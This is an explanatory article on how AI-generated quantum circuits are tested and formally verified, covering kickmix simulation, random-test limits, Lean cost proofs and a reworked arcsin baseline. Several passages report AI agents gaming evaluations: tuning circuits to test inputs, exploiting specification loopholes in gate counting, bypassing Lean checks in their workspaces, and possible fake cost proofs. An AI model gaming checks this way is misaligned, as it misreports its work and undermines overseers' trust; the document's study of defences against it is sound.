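Another option is to build the most demanding part of an algorithm from gates that an ordinary computer can simulate easily. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues did this in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), which estimated what a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. That attack consists mostly of adding points on an elliptic curve. The whole attack relies on interference, but each addition computes an ordinary function of bits.

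The group wrote the addition as a "kickmix" circuit, which may contain only three kinds of operation:

- **Reversible logic gates**, such as X, CNOT and Toffoli, change the values of bits.
- **Phase gates**, such as the controlled-Z, multiply an amplitude by −1 or another phase and leave the bits alone.
- **Erasure by measurement** clears an ancilla in the same way as in the cheaper three-bit AND circuit. It includes a Hadamard gate, but a measurement follows at once.

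The name refers to phase *kick*back (the sign change that an erasure can cause) and to *mix*ing classical states. A Hadamard gate on its own is not allowed, because it would create a superposition.

Suppose a kickmix circuit starts in a basis state, meaning a single string of bits. A logic gate turns the string into another string, and a phase gate changes only the factor in front of it. An erasure sets one bit to 0 and may flip the sign. The circuit therefore never has more than one string to keep track of. In the three-bit AND, with the qubits in the order *a*, *b*, *d*, ancilla, output and the inputs 1, 1 and 0, a run could go like this:

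1. The circuit starts in |11000⟩.
2. The first Toffoli gate writes *a* AND *b* into the ancilla, giving |11010⟩.
3. The second Toffoli gate does nothing, because *d* is 0.
4. The machine erases the ancilla. If the outcome is 1, the state is now −|11000⟩.
5. Because the outcome was 1, the machine applies a controlled-Z to *a* and *b*. Both are 1, so the sign flips back and the state is |11000⟩.

A full simulation would store 32 amplitudes for these five qubits, but a kickmix simulator stores five bits and a sign. For a circuit with finer phase gates, it stores an angle instead of the sign. The simulator picks each measurement outcome at random. If a designer forgets the controlled-Z, the sign is wrong in half of the runs in which the ancilla held a 1, so a few tests are enough to catch the mistake. The simulator also flips the sign at random whenever a circuit discards a qubit that still holds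 a 1, so tests can catch a failure to clear the workspace as well as a wrong answer.

The time for one test grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Khattar and colleagues at Google Quantum AI released a simulator that processes 60 billion instructions per second on one processor core by running up to 512 tests at once. It ran 102,400 tests on a circuit of 86 million gates in 150 seconds. Babbush and colleagues used 9,024 tests for point-addition circuits of up to 17 million operations. Those tests would take less than three seconds at that speed.

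They reported two versions of the circuit, one with 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates and the other with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Multiplying qubits by gates gives totals that differ by only 6%. To avoid helping attackers, the group kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that a hidden circuit has passed the tests and stays within the stated counts. By June, an outside group had described its own circuits, with similar counts, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026).

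The same test software became the basis of a public contest, ecdsa.fail. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 people took part, most of them with no background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates. In October, Khattar and colleagues prepared a second contest, with $150,000 in prizes, on subroutines for fusion simulation, chemistry and an optimisation algorithm. Shirobokov and colleagues also used kickmix to search for an arcsin routine that needs fewer resources.

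### What random tests can miss

If a circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent random tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Passing them all is therefore strong evidence that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. Babbush and colleagues argue that this is good enough for their attack, which would fail at most 1% of the time if 1% of the superposition had wrong values. Designers also use this tolerance to leave out gates that matter only for rare inputs.

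The tests are unlikely to catch rarer faults. A circuit that is wrong on one input in a million would pass all 9,024 tests more than 99% of the time. For some functions, the rare inputs are the ones that matter. The AND of 30 bits, for example, is 1 for exactly one of about a billion inputs. A circuit with no gates always outputs 0, so it is right on all the others, and 9,024 random tests have about a 1 in 120,000 chance of exposing it. A search for the lowest gate count would pick this circuit.

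Khattar and colleagues proved that if a fraction ε of tests on single strings would fail, the subroutine's errors on a superposition change the probability of any later measurement result by at most 2√ε. For ε = 1%, the bound is 0.2. It holds only if the tests draw inputs with the same probabilities that the superposition assigns to them. If an algorithm repeats the subroutine, the errors can add up. In the worst case, keeping the total below 0.1 over a million repetitions would require ε to be no more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Certifying that at the confidence level Khattar and colleagues use would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ tests without a failure.

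An AI search makes these weaknesses more serious, because it keeps trying circuits until one gets a good score. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) points out that some approximate circuits in the ecdsa.fail contest were tuned to the inputs used for testing. The usual defence is to generate the test inputs from a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the circuit, so that changing one gate changes all the tests. Even then, a contestant could keep adding pointless gates until the tests happened to be easy. Khattar and colleagues prevent this by mixing a secret number into the hash.

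The checking software can have faults too. Babbush and colleagues thank Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits for finding a bug that would have let someone forge an earlier version of their zero-knowledge proof.

### Language models with an automatic evaluator

In mid-October 2026, Gu and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Anthropic, reported a search for circuits for eight tasks from chemistry, optimisation, physics simulation, numerical computation and number theory. They gave Anthropic's model Claude a plain-language description of each task, and Claude wrote Python programs that generate circuits. A separate evaluator checked each circuit and returned either errors or a score. The search pursued several designs at once and kept the promising ones to modify further.

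A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and the score as the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits in use at once. If all of a circuit's T gates come from Toffoli gates, at four each, this score is a quarter of *Q*·*T*, so the two fall by the same percentage. Like a kickmix simulator, the evaluator follows a string of bits and a sign through sampled runs. It checks the output, the phase and the workspace, and for some tasks it allows a small share of failures.

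In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits needed both fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best published ones. Anthropic describes some of the improvements as tenfold or more. The search for a point-addition circuit ran for about 53 hours, during which people occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely.

The eighth task was modular inversion, a kind of division that point addition requires. Working modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. An efficient classical method called divsteps makes a long series of choices that depend on the current values. A reversible circuit would normally have to record every choice, which takes too many qubits. Claude's design instead reconstructs some of the earlier choices from the values still in the circuit. Reconstruction takes extra gates, so the circuit uses it only for choices that need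 few of them and records the others. This gives a better trade-off between qubits and Toffoli gates, and it made divsteps practical for this purpose for the first time.

Crichigno and Flammia, of the quantum software company Phasecraft, avoided random tests by choosing problems for which an ordinary computer can decide exactly whether a solution is valid. They finalized the checking program before any agent began to compete. The agents, also built on Claude, submitted programs that had to work for a range of problem sizes.

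| Task | Cost measure | Largest size | Reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing particles such as electrons on qubits | Total Pauli weight | 225 qubits | 37% | Jordan–Wigner encoding |
| Arranging a simulation on a grid of qubits | SWAP gates | 64 qubits | 73% | Standard swap network |
| Building circuits that apply phases | CNOT gates | 8 qubits | up to 66% | Standard synthesis |

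The Pauli weight is the number of qubits each term in the energy formula acts on, summed over all the terms. A SWAP gate exchanges the states of two qubits, which a machine must do when it has to combine qubits that are not neighbours. SWAP and CNOT are both Clifford gates, so removing them would not change *Q*·*T*.

The first result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The agents' best encoding has a total weight of 10,749, which is 37% below the Jordan–Wigner encoding's 17,025 but only 11% below the 12,020 of another standard encoding scored by the same program. The swap network was also a weak baseline, since a simple rule beat it on every case the researchers tried before the agents started.

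An exact check helps only if the checking program is correct, so Crichigno and Flammia tested theirs on a solved case, on deliberately broken solutions and on published results. Their first draft of the checker for phase circuits checked the phases but not the qubits' final values, so a circuit that skipped its uncomputing would have passed at half the cost. They fixed this before recording any scores.

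### Proofs for known algorithms

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QEDIA*, built a system in Lean for proving quantum programs correct. It uses a quantum version of Hoare logic, in which each claim consists of a condition on the state before a program runs, the program itself, and a condition that holds afterwards. Rules combine claims about short pieces of a program into a claim about the whole. Language-model agents wrote the library and the proofs under human supervision.

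They verified eleven programs. One is the quantum Fourier transform, a part of many quantum algorithms, and the proof holds for any number of qubits. Another tries to apply a certain gate, measures an ancilla to see whether it worked, and tries again if it did not. It is proven to succeed within *N* attempts with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is 99.9% for five attempts. A third simulates a simple magnet in *N* small steps, and the proven limit on its error halves when *N* doubles.

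According to *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), QEDIA proves that programs are correct but doesn't bound their gate counts. The paper's own Lean framework requires both a correctness proof and a bound. The paper warns that an AI agent can prove a circuit correct and then prove an unrelated gate count. For instance, a SWAP gate can be built from three CNOTs, and an agent might "prove" that count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. An agent could also count a subroutine that uses many gates as a single gate, or leave out the repeated runs that an algorithm needs.

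In Lean-QuantumAlg, a human-reviewed file states the problem, the operations a solution may use and the resources each one requires. The framework then computes the result and the resources used from the same execution of the algorithm. Earlier tools linked correctness to gate and qubit counts for individual circuits, but they did not count repeated runs or the classical calculations that follow a measurement.

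Zhang and colleagues used agents to prove nine algorithms correct, from short textbook examples and Grover's search to attacks on 2,048-bit RSA and an elliptic-curve system. The RSA proof draws on 192,975 lines of code. To know what the theorem means, someone who trusts the framework has to read about 830 of those lines, or about 4,400 if they trust only Lean and its standard mathematics library. Lean checks the rest, but it cannot check whether the stated problem is the one people wanted to solve.

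All nine algorithms and QEDIA's eleven programs were already known. New designs with proofs did exist, but on a smaller scale. Song, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Data Verification is the Future of Quantum Computing Copilots*, combined exhaustive search with Lean and another automatic checker, Z3, to find more than 200,000 correct adders that work for numbers of any length. All are variants of one published adder, made by rearranging the gates in its two repeating blocks.

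The tests could not check a new algorithm for simulating matter. Such an algorithm has to prepare superpositions, which kickmix does not allow, so Khattar and colleagues had to use formulas to estimate the resources for that part of a chemistry subroutine. Nobody could simulate a complete circuit with thousands of logical qubits either. Proof was not limited by circuit size, but researchers had mostly used it to confirm algorithms that people had already worked out.

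## November 2026: how the paper defined and counted cost

In the Gemini 4 project, proof became part of the search. A circuit counted as a result only after Lean had checked that it worked and had the cost the agent claimed. Cost therefore needed a definition exact enough for a computer to apply. Shirobokov and colleagues wrote one into a Lean library, which also contains a small programming language for quantum algorithms and rules for proving facts about programs written in it.

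### The counting rules

A circuit in the library is a list of gates acting on a fixed number of qubits. The list can contain nine elementary gates: a set of Clifford gates, the T gate, the SWAP and the Toffoli. A circuit can also measure a qubit and let the outcome decide which gates come next. The library tallies each type of gate separately, and each specification sets the prices. These are the rules behind the spacetime cost, *Q*·*T*, of the arcsin routine and the three simulations:

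| Item | How it enters the cost |
|---|---|
| Logical qubits | *Q* is the largest number in use at once, ancillas included |
| T gate | 1 |
| Toffoli gate | 4 T gates |
| Clifford gate | 0 |
| Measurement | 0 |
| Gates that depend on a measurement outcome | Only the branch with the most T gates counts |
| Ancillas | All start at 0, and the circuit pays for any other starting state |

The value assigned to each Toffoli gate in the count comes from Gidney's temporary logical-AND. Clifford gates add nothing to the total because Litinski's method absorbs them into measurements.

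Because *Q* is a peak, a qubit that the circuit needs only once adds as much to the cost as one it needs throughout. This favors circuits that share workspace. The new cytochrome P450 circuit, for instance, gets workspace qubits from the register that will later hold its answer, which saves T gates without raising *Q*.

The last rule matters because many circuits rely on a phase-gradient state. This is a register in an even superposition of all the numbers it can hold, with the phase turning by a fixed angle from each number to the next. Adding *x* to the register shifts this pattern by *x* places, which multiplies the whole state by a phase proportional to *x*. The circuit can therefore perform a rotation with an ordinary adder, and it can reuse the register because the addition leaves it unchanged. The paper's rules require the circuit to make this state afresh in every run, rather than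 treat it as given or carry it over from an earlier run. In the cytochrome P450 circuit, making the state takes only 1,036 of about 1.3 billion T gates, but the register occupies 11 of the 333 qubits, so it accounts for about 3% of the cost.

Multiplying the qubit and T-gate counts also keeps agents away from extreme designs. An agent scored only on T gates could reduce them by spreading a lookup table over more and more ancillas, and one scored only on qubits could recompute intermediate values each time instead of storing them. Shirobokov and colleagues add that each of the three new simulation circuits has fewer qubits and T gates than its baseline. Any other formula that rises with both counts would also show an improvement, though of a different size. That argument does not apply to T depth or active volume, which depend on how the gates are arranged.

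### A five-line example

Suppose a circuit should multiply the amplitude by e^(iπ/4) when the bits *a*, *b* and *d* are all 1, and otherwise do nothing. The deliberately clumsy version below has three input qubits and three ancillas, *u*, *v* and *w*.

| Line | What the circuit does | T gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Toffoli gate writes *a* AND *b* into *w* | 4 |
| 2 | A Toffoli gate writes *w* AND *d* into *v* | 4 |
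| 3 | A T gate acts on *v* | 1 |
| 4 | A Toffoli gate repeats line 1, which clears *w* | 4 |
| 5 | A Hadamard gate acts on *v* and the machine measures it. If the outcome is 1, the circuit resets *v* and flips the sign of every state in which *a*, *b* and *d* are all 1 | 0 or 4 |

In lines 1 and 2 the target qubit starts at 0, so the circuit can write the AND straight into it. In line 4 the target already holds a value, so the four-T method has to compute the AND in the spare ancilla *u* first. The sign flip in line 5 is equivalent to a Toffoli gate between two Hadamard gates, and it uses *u* in the same way.

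Line 5 contains the branch. One outcome requires no T gates and the other requires four, so the count includes four. The total is 4 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 17 T gates on six qubits, for a spacetime cost of 102.

An agent could improve the circuit by clearing *v* before *w*. While *w* still holds *a* AND *b*, a controlled-Z on *w* and *d*, which is a Clifford gate, flips the right signs. Another measurement then clears *w*, followed if necessary by a controlled-Z on *a* and *b*. Neither branch now needs T gates, and the circuit no longer needs *u*. That leaves 9 T gates on five qubits, for a cost of 45. This is a 2.27-fold reduction, and the circuit still does the same thing.

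### Expected cost and oracle queries

Some programs repeat a step until a measurement shows that it has worked. No fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough, so their worst-case cost has no limit. For these programs, the library can instead calculate an expected cost by multiplying the cost of each command by the probability that the program reaches it, then adding the results.

In the clumsy circuit above, lines 1 to 4 always run and use 13 T gates. The correction in line 5 runs half the time, so it adds two on average. The expected count is 15 T gates, and the worst case is 17.

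For a loop, suppose that each attempt has a price of 1 and succeeds with probability 3/4. The program always makes the first attempt, needs a second with probability 1/4 and a third with probability 1/16, so the expected cost is

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

The library has a rule that bounds the cost of a loop by the cost of one pass multiplied by the expected number of passes, so agents do not have to add up such a series every time.

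In this second kind of count, researchers choose how much each operation counts. For parallel search, one round of simultaneous oracle queries counts as 1, and everything else counts as 0, including T gates, measurements and any number of extra qubits. A round counts as 1 whether it contains one query or the full number allowed. This is the usual convention for search problems, and it assumes that the oracle takes up most of the running time. The 2.57-fold gain in parallel search therefore measures something different from the 2.49-fold gain for cytochrome P450.

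The library can also rank algorithms by how their cost grows with the input size *N*. In many cases the agents must prove a bound of the form *c*·*N*^*a*. The ranking compares the exponents *a* first and uses the constants *c* only to break ties. By this rule 50·*N*^0.5 ranks above 2·*N*^0.6, even though the second is smaller until *N* reaches about 10¹⁴. All the search algorithms in the comparison need a number of rounds proportional to √*N*, so their ranking depends on the constants.

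### Inside a specification

A specification is a Lean file with some parts left blank. Shirobokov and colleagues print a shortened version of the fusion specification, in which a charged particle moves through hydrogen containing 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons.

The researchers' part of the file describes how the qubits store the momentum of each moving particle and gives the formula for the system's energy, *H*. From *H* comes the operation e^(−i*Ht*), which turns the state of the system now into its state a time *t* later. The circuit must imitate this operation. Let |ψ⟩ be the starting state of the particles, |0…0⟩ the ancillas, and *W* the operation that the circuit performs on both. The correctness theorem requires

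‖*W*(|ψ⟩ ⊗ |0…0⟩) − e^(iφ)(e^(−i*Ht*)|ψ⟩) ⊗ |0…0⟩‖ ≤ 0.01

where ⊗ joins the two registers into one state. The first term is the state that the circuit produces, and the second is the ideal one. The factor e^(iφ) is a phase common to every amplitude, which no measurement can detect. The double bars stand for the length of the difference: square the size of the difference in each amplitude, add the squares and take the square root. A length of at most 0.01 guarantees that the probability of any measurement result is within one percentage point of the ideal value. If the circuit leaves some amplitude in states where an ancilla is not 0, that amplitude counts towards the 0.01 as well.

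The theorem has to hold for every arrangement of the protons, every permitted starting momentum of the particle, ten values of *t* and every way of dividing the electrons between the two spin directions. It also has to hold for every state |ψ⟩ on the simulation's grid that electrons could physically be in, which means every state whose sign flips when two electrons of the same spin trade places. A circuit may do anything to other states, and the new fusion circuit's design relies on this.

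The researchers' part also includes the cost function. It covers all 500 simulation runs used to extract the stopping power, 50 for each of the ten values of *t*. The paper reports the average per run for both the new circuit and the baseline, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

The agents must fill five blanks:

1. the number of ancillas
2. the circuit
3. its claimed cost
4. a proof of the correctness theorem
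5. a proof that the circuit has the claimed cost

Lean marks each blank with the word *sorry*, its standard placeholder for a missing definition or proof. The researchers told the agents to lower the cost but did not suggest how. They put what they knew about the physics into the specification and did not steer the agents during the search.

### Hoare triples

Like QEDIA, the library uses quantum Hoare logic, whose before-and-after claims are called Hoare triples. For an ordinary program, the triple

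{*x* > 4} add 1 to *x* {*x* > 5}

means that whenever *x* is greater than 4 at the start, the program finishes and *x* is then greater than 5. A proof usually works backwards. It starts from the desired result, *x* > 5, and asks what must be true just before the last command, then before the one preceding it, and so on to the beginning. The answer at each point is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that still guarantees the result. Here it is *x* > 4.

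A quantum state can satisfy a condition partly, so the logic replaces true and false with a number from 0 to 1. For example, the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ satisfies the condition "the qubit is 0" to the degree |α|², the probability that a measurement gives 0. If the program is a single Hadamard gate, the weakest precondition is "the qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2", which α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ satisfies to the degree |α + β|²/2. For a qubit that starts at 0, this is ½, which matches the probability of measuring 0 after the gate. A quantum triple is valid if the final state always satisfies the second condition to at least the degree that the starting state satisfied the first.

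Measurements and loops fit into the same scheme. For a loop, the weakest precondition is the limit of the preconditions for one pass, two passes, three passes and so on. Existing Lean tools for this kind of reasoning work only if every collection of conditions has a strongest and a weakest combination. Not every collection of quantum conditions does, so the researchers had to write their own tools, based on a logic that Feng and Ying published in 2021.

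The correctness and cost theorems refer to the same circuit, so the gate count cannot be unrelated to the circuit proved correct, a problem Zhang and colleagues warned about. For the simulations, the correctness proof and the count both cover the same final list of Clifford gates, T gates and measurements.

### The external verifier

Agents can edit any file in their own workspace, so a success message there proves little. An agent could weaken the theorem, change the definition of a T gate's cost, add the desired result as an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) or switch off Lean's checks. The researchers therefore kept the grading out of the agents' reach. They froze one version of each specification, and an external verifier reran every submission in a clean environment. It used Comparator, a program built to judge Lean proofs from untrusted sources. To pass, a submission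 had to meet three requirements:

- The theorems, and every definition they depend on, match the frozen file.
- The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and no blanks remain.
- The cost in the proved theorem works out to the number that the agent claimed.

A file that made T gates free would fail the first requirement, even if every proof in it were valid.

The same check ran before any solution entered the shared wiki. A new solution normally also had to lower the cost by at least 5%, so other teams did not have to keep adapting to tiny changes. Agents could use rough numerical estimates to decide what to try next, but the estimates never counted as results.

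### Loopholes in the specifications

The verifier compares a submission with the specification, so it cannot detect a mistake in the specification. Shirobokov and colleagues report that some candidates exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered their measured cost without improving the circuits. Researchers and teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications. The published versions for the three simulations express every Toffoli gate as Clifford and T gates, so there is no separate Toffoli cost to exploit.

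Other candidates had broken proofs or relied on inaccurate estimates from scripts. Some had bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' own workspace. The external verifier and criticism from other teams at the conferences filtered these out. A candidate that exploits a loophole in the specification is harder to catch because its proof is valid, and only a person who knows what the specification was meant to require can recognize the loophole.

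The cytochrome P450 specification shows how researchers can rule out circuits that pass without computing anything. The task is to estimate the energies of a molecule's lowest states to within 1 millihartree, a small unit of energy used in chemistry. If the specification had covered only the lowest state, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning that state's energy. The specification therefore requires one circuit to work for every state up to 100 millihartree above the lowest. A circuit that ignores its input gives the same estimates for every state, and those estimates can be within 1 millihartree of both the top and bottom of the range only if the range is at most 2 millihartree wide.

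The search specification has similar protections. Gates other than the oracle are not counted, so they must not depend on which items are marked. Otherwise an agent could build the answer into one of these gates and make no queries. The algorithm must also succeed with certainty, because an agent could otherwise save queries by accepting a higher chance of failure.

Mistakes of this kind also occur in ordinary mathematics. Zhang and colleagues mention an ambiguous problem posed by Paul Erdős that needed a second proof after people clarified its meaning. They also cite an audit of Lean benchmarks that found mistranslated problems and trivially true statements.

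### What a passing proof guarantees

A proof that passes the verifier shows that a circuit with the stated cost performs the specified operation within the specified error. The gate count is exact, and for photochemistry it is 100,444,225,133 T gates on 6,033 qubits.

The photochemistry circuit has not been fully written down, because it includes more than three million rotations whose angles come from a lengthy classical calculation that nobody has yet carried out at this size. The Lean proof shows that suitable angles exist, and that sequences of Clifford and T gates can approximate the rotations closely enough within the stated count. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, a known method would find the angles in a time that grows as a power of their number. The baseline's angles have not been calculated either, and it would need more of them.

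Lean cannot verify that the specification describes the physics well. The formula for *H* might omit an effect that matters in a real fusion capsule, or the grid might be too coarse, and the theorem would still be true. Koppens (2026), in *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations*, addresses part of this problem. He built a system of AI agents that translated a standard quantum computing textbook into Lean. The system covered all but four of its 509 target items and fixed 24 mistakes in the textbook. Koppens argues that such a library has to capture the physical meaning of the text as well as its mathematics. His library keeps the postulates of quantum mechanics in a separate layer, which makes it easier to see which physical assumptions a theorem depends on but can't show that a particular model of hydrogen is accurate.

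The theorems give the cost of the new circuits, but the baseline costs come from earlier published estimates, some of which the researchers updated. No theorem shows that a baseline is the best available, so the headline ratios combine a proven number with one that readers have to judge as they would any other estimate.

A specification can also limit gains by ruling out improvements that agents could otherwise make. To match its baseline, the photochemistry specification requires the circuit to be correct for every possible input, including states that electrons can never be in. The fusion specification does not require this. For cytochrome P450, the researchers fixed how the energy formula breaks into simpler terms, to separate improvements in the circuit from improvements in the formula. Better ways of breaking up the formula had produced much of the progress in earlier work.

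### What the cost leaves out

The count leaves out error correction, routing (bringing distant qubits together so that a gate can act on them) and layout (the arrangement of data qubits and magic-state factories on a chip). Shirobokov and colleagues want to extend their specifications to all three, so that agents could adapt an algorithm to a particular error-correcting code or design the two together.

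*Q*·*T* also excludes classical computing, even though a quantum machine needs an ordinary computer to calculate rotation angles beforehand and to process measurement results. The framework of Zhang and colleagues does set limits on classical operations and storage.

The fusion and photochemistry counts also leave out two quantum steps, the preparation of the starting state and the final readout. Shirobokov and colleagues consider these negligible for fusion. For photochemistry, they follow the baseline in omitting them and cite earlier work in which simulating the motion took orders of magnitude more computation than preparing the state.

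Leaving out a step that both circuits need makes the ratio between them look larger. If preparing the photochemistry state added 1% of the baseline's cost to each circuit, the reduction would fall from 8.22 times to about 7.7. If it added 10%, the reduction would be about 5. So the published ratio is close to the full one only if preparation is a small part of the total.

The cytochrome P450 count includes reading out the energy, but it assumes that the machine starts in exactly the state whose energy it is measuring. In practice, chemists can prepare only an approximation. If a measurement would find the prepared state to be the lowest-energy state with probability *p*, the machine needs an average of 1/*p* runs to obtain the lowest energy, or ten runs at *p* = 0.1. The extra runs multiply the counts for the old and new circuits equally, so they don't change the 2.49-fold reduction. But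 they lengthen the wait for an answer, as does preparing the approximate state again before each run.

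## The arcsin routine and parallel search: two results under two measures

The inverse sine of a number *y*, written arcsin(*y*), is the angle whose sine is *y*. Quantum algorithms use it to turn a number stored in a register into an amplitude. Rotating a qubit that starts at 0 by an angle θ gives |1⟩ the amplitude sin θ. To produce the amplitude 0.5, a circuit has to compute arcsin(0.5), which is about 0.524 radians, or 30 degrees. Algorithms that solve systems of linear equations or load probability distributions do this for many values at once, in superposition. Shirobokov and colleagues note that computing arcsin often uses most of the non-Clifford gates in such a rotation.

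The arcsin routine works on numbers with a fixed size of 25 bits, with one bit for the sign, one for the whole-number part and 23 for the fraction. Neighbouring values are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The circuit must add an approximation of arcsin(*y*) to a second 25-bit register, with an error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for each of the 16,777,217 values of *y* from −1 to 1. It must also leave *y* unchanged and return its ancillas to 0, whatever number the second register held at the start. The two registers together have 2⁵⁰ possible starting values, about 10¹⁵, and the Lean proof covers them all.

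Arcsin is hard to approximate near −1 and 1 because its slope, 1/√(1 − *y*²), grows without limit there. It rises by 0.001 between 0 and 0.001, but by 0.045 between 0.999 and 1. A single polynomial that follows the curve closely in the middle fits badly at the ends.

### The 2018 circuit

The baseline comes from Häner, Roetteler and Svore (2018), in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic*, who borrowed a method from a library of ordinary mathematical software. For inputs up to 0.5 their circuit evaluates a polynomial. For larger inputs it uses the identity

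arcsin(*x*) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − *x*)/2)).

With *x* = 0.9, the square root is 0.2236, whose arcsin is 0.2255, and π/2 − 2 × 0.2255 gives the correct 1.120. The argument of the arcsin on the right is never above 0.5, so the same polynomial works for both cases, but the circuit must now also compute a square root.

It gets √*z* by multiplying *z* by 1/√*z*, and it finds 1/√*z* by Newton's method, which improves a guess *g* by replacing it with

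*g*(1.5 − *zg*²/2).

If *z* is 0.25, the answer is 2, and a first guess of 1.5 becomes 1.828, then 1.978, then 1.9997. Each step takes three multiplications, counting the squaring, and two more to clear the intermediate results. The circuit must later run all the steps backwards to clear the guesses themselves, so three steps take 30 multiplications in total. On 35-bit numbers, the size used in the baseline, each multiplication takes 2,094 Toffoli gates.

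Shirobokov and colleagues add up the two main parts of this circuit:

| Part of the baseline | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|
| Polynomial, computed and then cleared | 34,608 |
| Square root, computed and then cleared | 75,536 |
| Total | 110,144 |

At four T gates per Toffoli, the total is 440,576 T gates. The peak is 245 qubits, set by the square root, which needs more qubits than the polynomial. The spacetime cost is therefore 440,576 × 245, or about 1.08 × 10⁸. The new circuit uses 3,698 T gates and 100 qubits, for a spacetime cost of 369,800. The ratio is about 292, which the researchers report as 290.

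### Why "speedup" is the wrong word

The new circuit uses 119 times fewer T gates and 2.45 times fewer qubits, and the ratio of 292 is the product of these two factors. On a machine that performs one T gate at a time, the routine would finish about 119 times sooner, not 290 times as the blog post's wording suggests, because the factor of 2.45 is a saving in memory.

An algorithm that calls the routine would gain less. If arcsin accounted for 90% of its T gates, cutting that share by a factor of 119 would leave 10.8% of the original total, so the whole algorithm would run about nine times faster. The saving in qubits would also be smaller. An algorithm that holds 1,000 other logical qubits while it computes the arcsin would need 1,100 qubits during that step instead of 1,245, or 12% fewer.

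### Testing the baseline

The comparison favours the old circuit in two ways. First, the old circuit's largest error is about 10⁻⁶, eight times what the new specification allows, and a more accurate version would need more gates. Häner and colleagues also tested a version with 50-bit numbers and four Newton steps. By their formulas, with the same polynomial degree, it would cost about 3.5 × 10⁸, or 950 times as much as the new circuit. That version is more accurate than the specification requires, since each Newton step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, but it shows how steeply the cost rises with accuracy. Second, the old circuit's total leaves out the smaller blocks that choose between the two cases and combine their results, and the registers that the circuit has to keep throughout. For these reasons, Shirobokov and colleagues call the total of 1.08 × 10⁸ a lower bound.

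But the gate count is probably too high. The polynomial's 34,608 Toffoli gates are twice 17,304, which is the entry for a different function, exp(−*x*), in the table by Häner and colleagues. The arcsin entry for the same accuracy and degree is 7,784. Their formula for the arcsin routine, including the smaller blocks, gives 91,240 Toffoli gates, which is below the supposed lower bound of 110,144. With 245 qubits, this count would reduce the ratio from 292 to 242.

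The omitted registers more than offset this, because the old circuit must also hold the input and the polynomial's result, each 35 bits long, while it computes the square root. Adding those 70 qubits brings the ratio back up to 311. The two mistakes roughly cancel, so 290 is a reasonable figure for the circuit that Häner and colleagues designed in 2018.

That circuit has held up well as a baseline among published ways of computing arcsin. *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates* (2025) reworks its polynomial part and describes two alternatives as requiring more resources, one because it computes a sine several times and the other because its gate count grows as the cube of the number of bits. Shirobokov and colleagues also tried the public code for CORDIC, a newer method that builds up the angle by shifting and adding. On 25-bit inputs, its largest error was 0.009, far above the limit.

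But more efficient versions of the 2018 circuit's parts now exist. In a footnote, the researchers cite a circuit by Khattar and colleagues that computes 1/√*x* with 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits. They estimate that it could cut the gates for the square root by a factor of up to ten and the resources for the whole baseline by a factor of up to three. With a baseline three times smaller, the 292-fold reduction would fall to about 97-fold.

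A new count gives nearly the same result. It includes 15,568 Toffoli gates for the polynomial (the arcsin entry, doubled to account for clearing), 7,735 for the inverse square root, and 4,188 to multiply by *z* and undo the multiplication, as well as the two omitted registers.

| Version of the baseline | T gates | Qubits | Cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted in the paper | 440,576 | 245 | 1.08 × 10⁸ | 292 times |
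| Complete formula from 2018 | 364,960 | 245 | 8.9 × 10⁷ | 242 times |
| Complete formula, with two more registers | 364,960 | 315 | 1.15 × 10⁸ | 311 times |
| Newer square root, with two more registers | 109,964 | 330 | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 98 times |

The newer square root is also more accurate than the old one, so the last row removes most of the baseline's advantage in precision. The figure in that row may still be too high, because the 2018 circuit adds two *n*-bit numbers with about 2*n* Toffoli gates, while Gidney's adder needs about *n* but uses more ancillas. For photochemistry and cytochrome P450, Shirobokov and colleagues updated the baselines with later techniques before comparing. They did not do so for arcsin, so a reduction of about 100 times is a better estimate of how much the agents improved on what was known in 2026.

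### How the new circuit computes arcsin

The new circuit has no square root and no Newton steps. It relies on a table:

1. It notes the sign of *y* and continues with the positive value |*y*|, because arcsin(−*y*) = −arcsin(*y*).
2. It sets aside the part of the answer that equals |*y*| itself, which only has to be added. For |*y*| = 0.75, arcsin is 0.848, so the remainder still to be found is 0.098.
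3. It finds which of 440 intervals contains |*y*|, and how far along the interval |*y*| lies. Call this position *t*.
4. It looks up three coefficients for the interval, *A*, *B* and *C*, and adds *A* + *Bt* + *Ct*² to the output.
5. It erases the coefficients by measurement and undoes steps 3 and 1.

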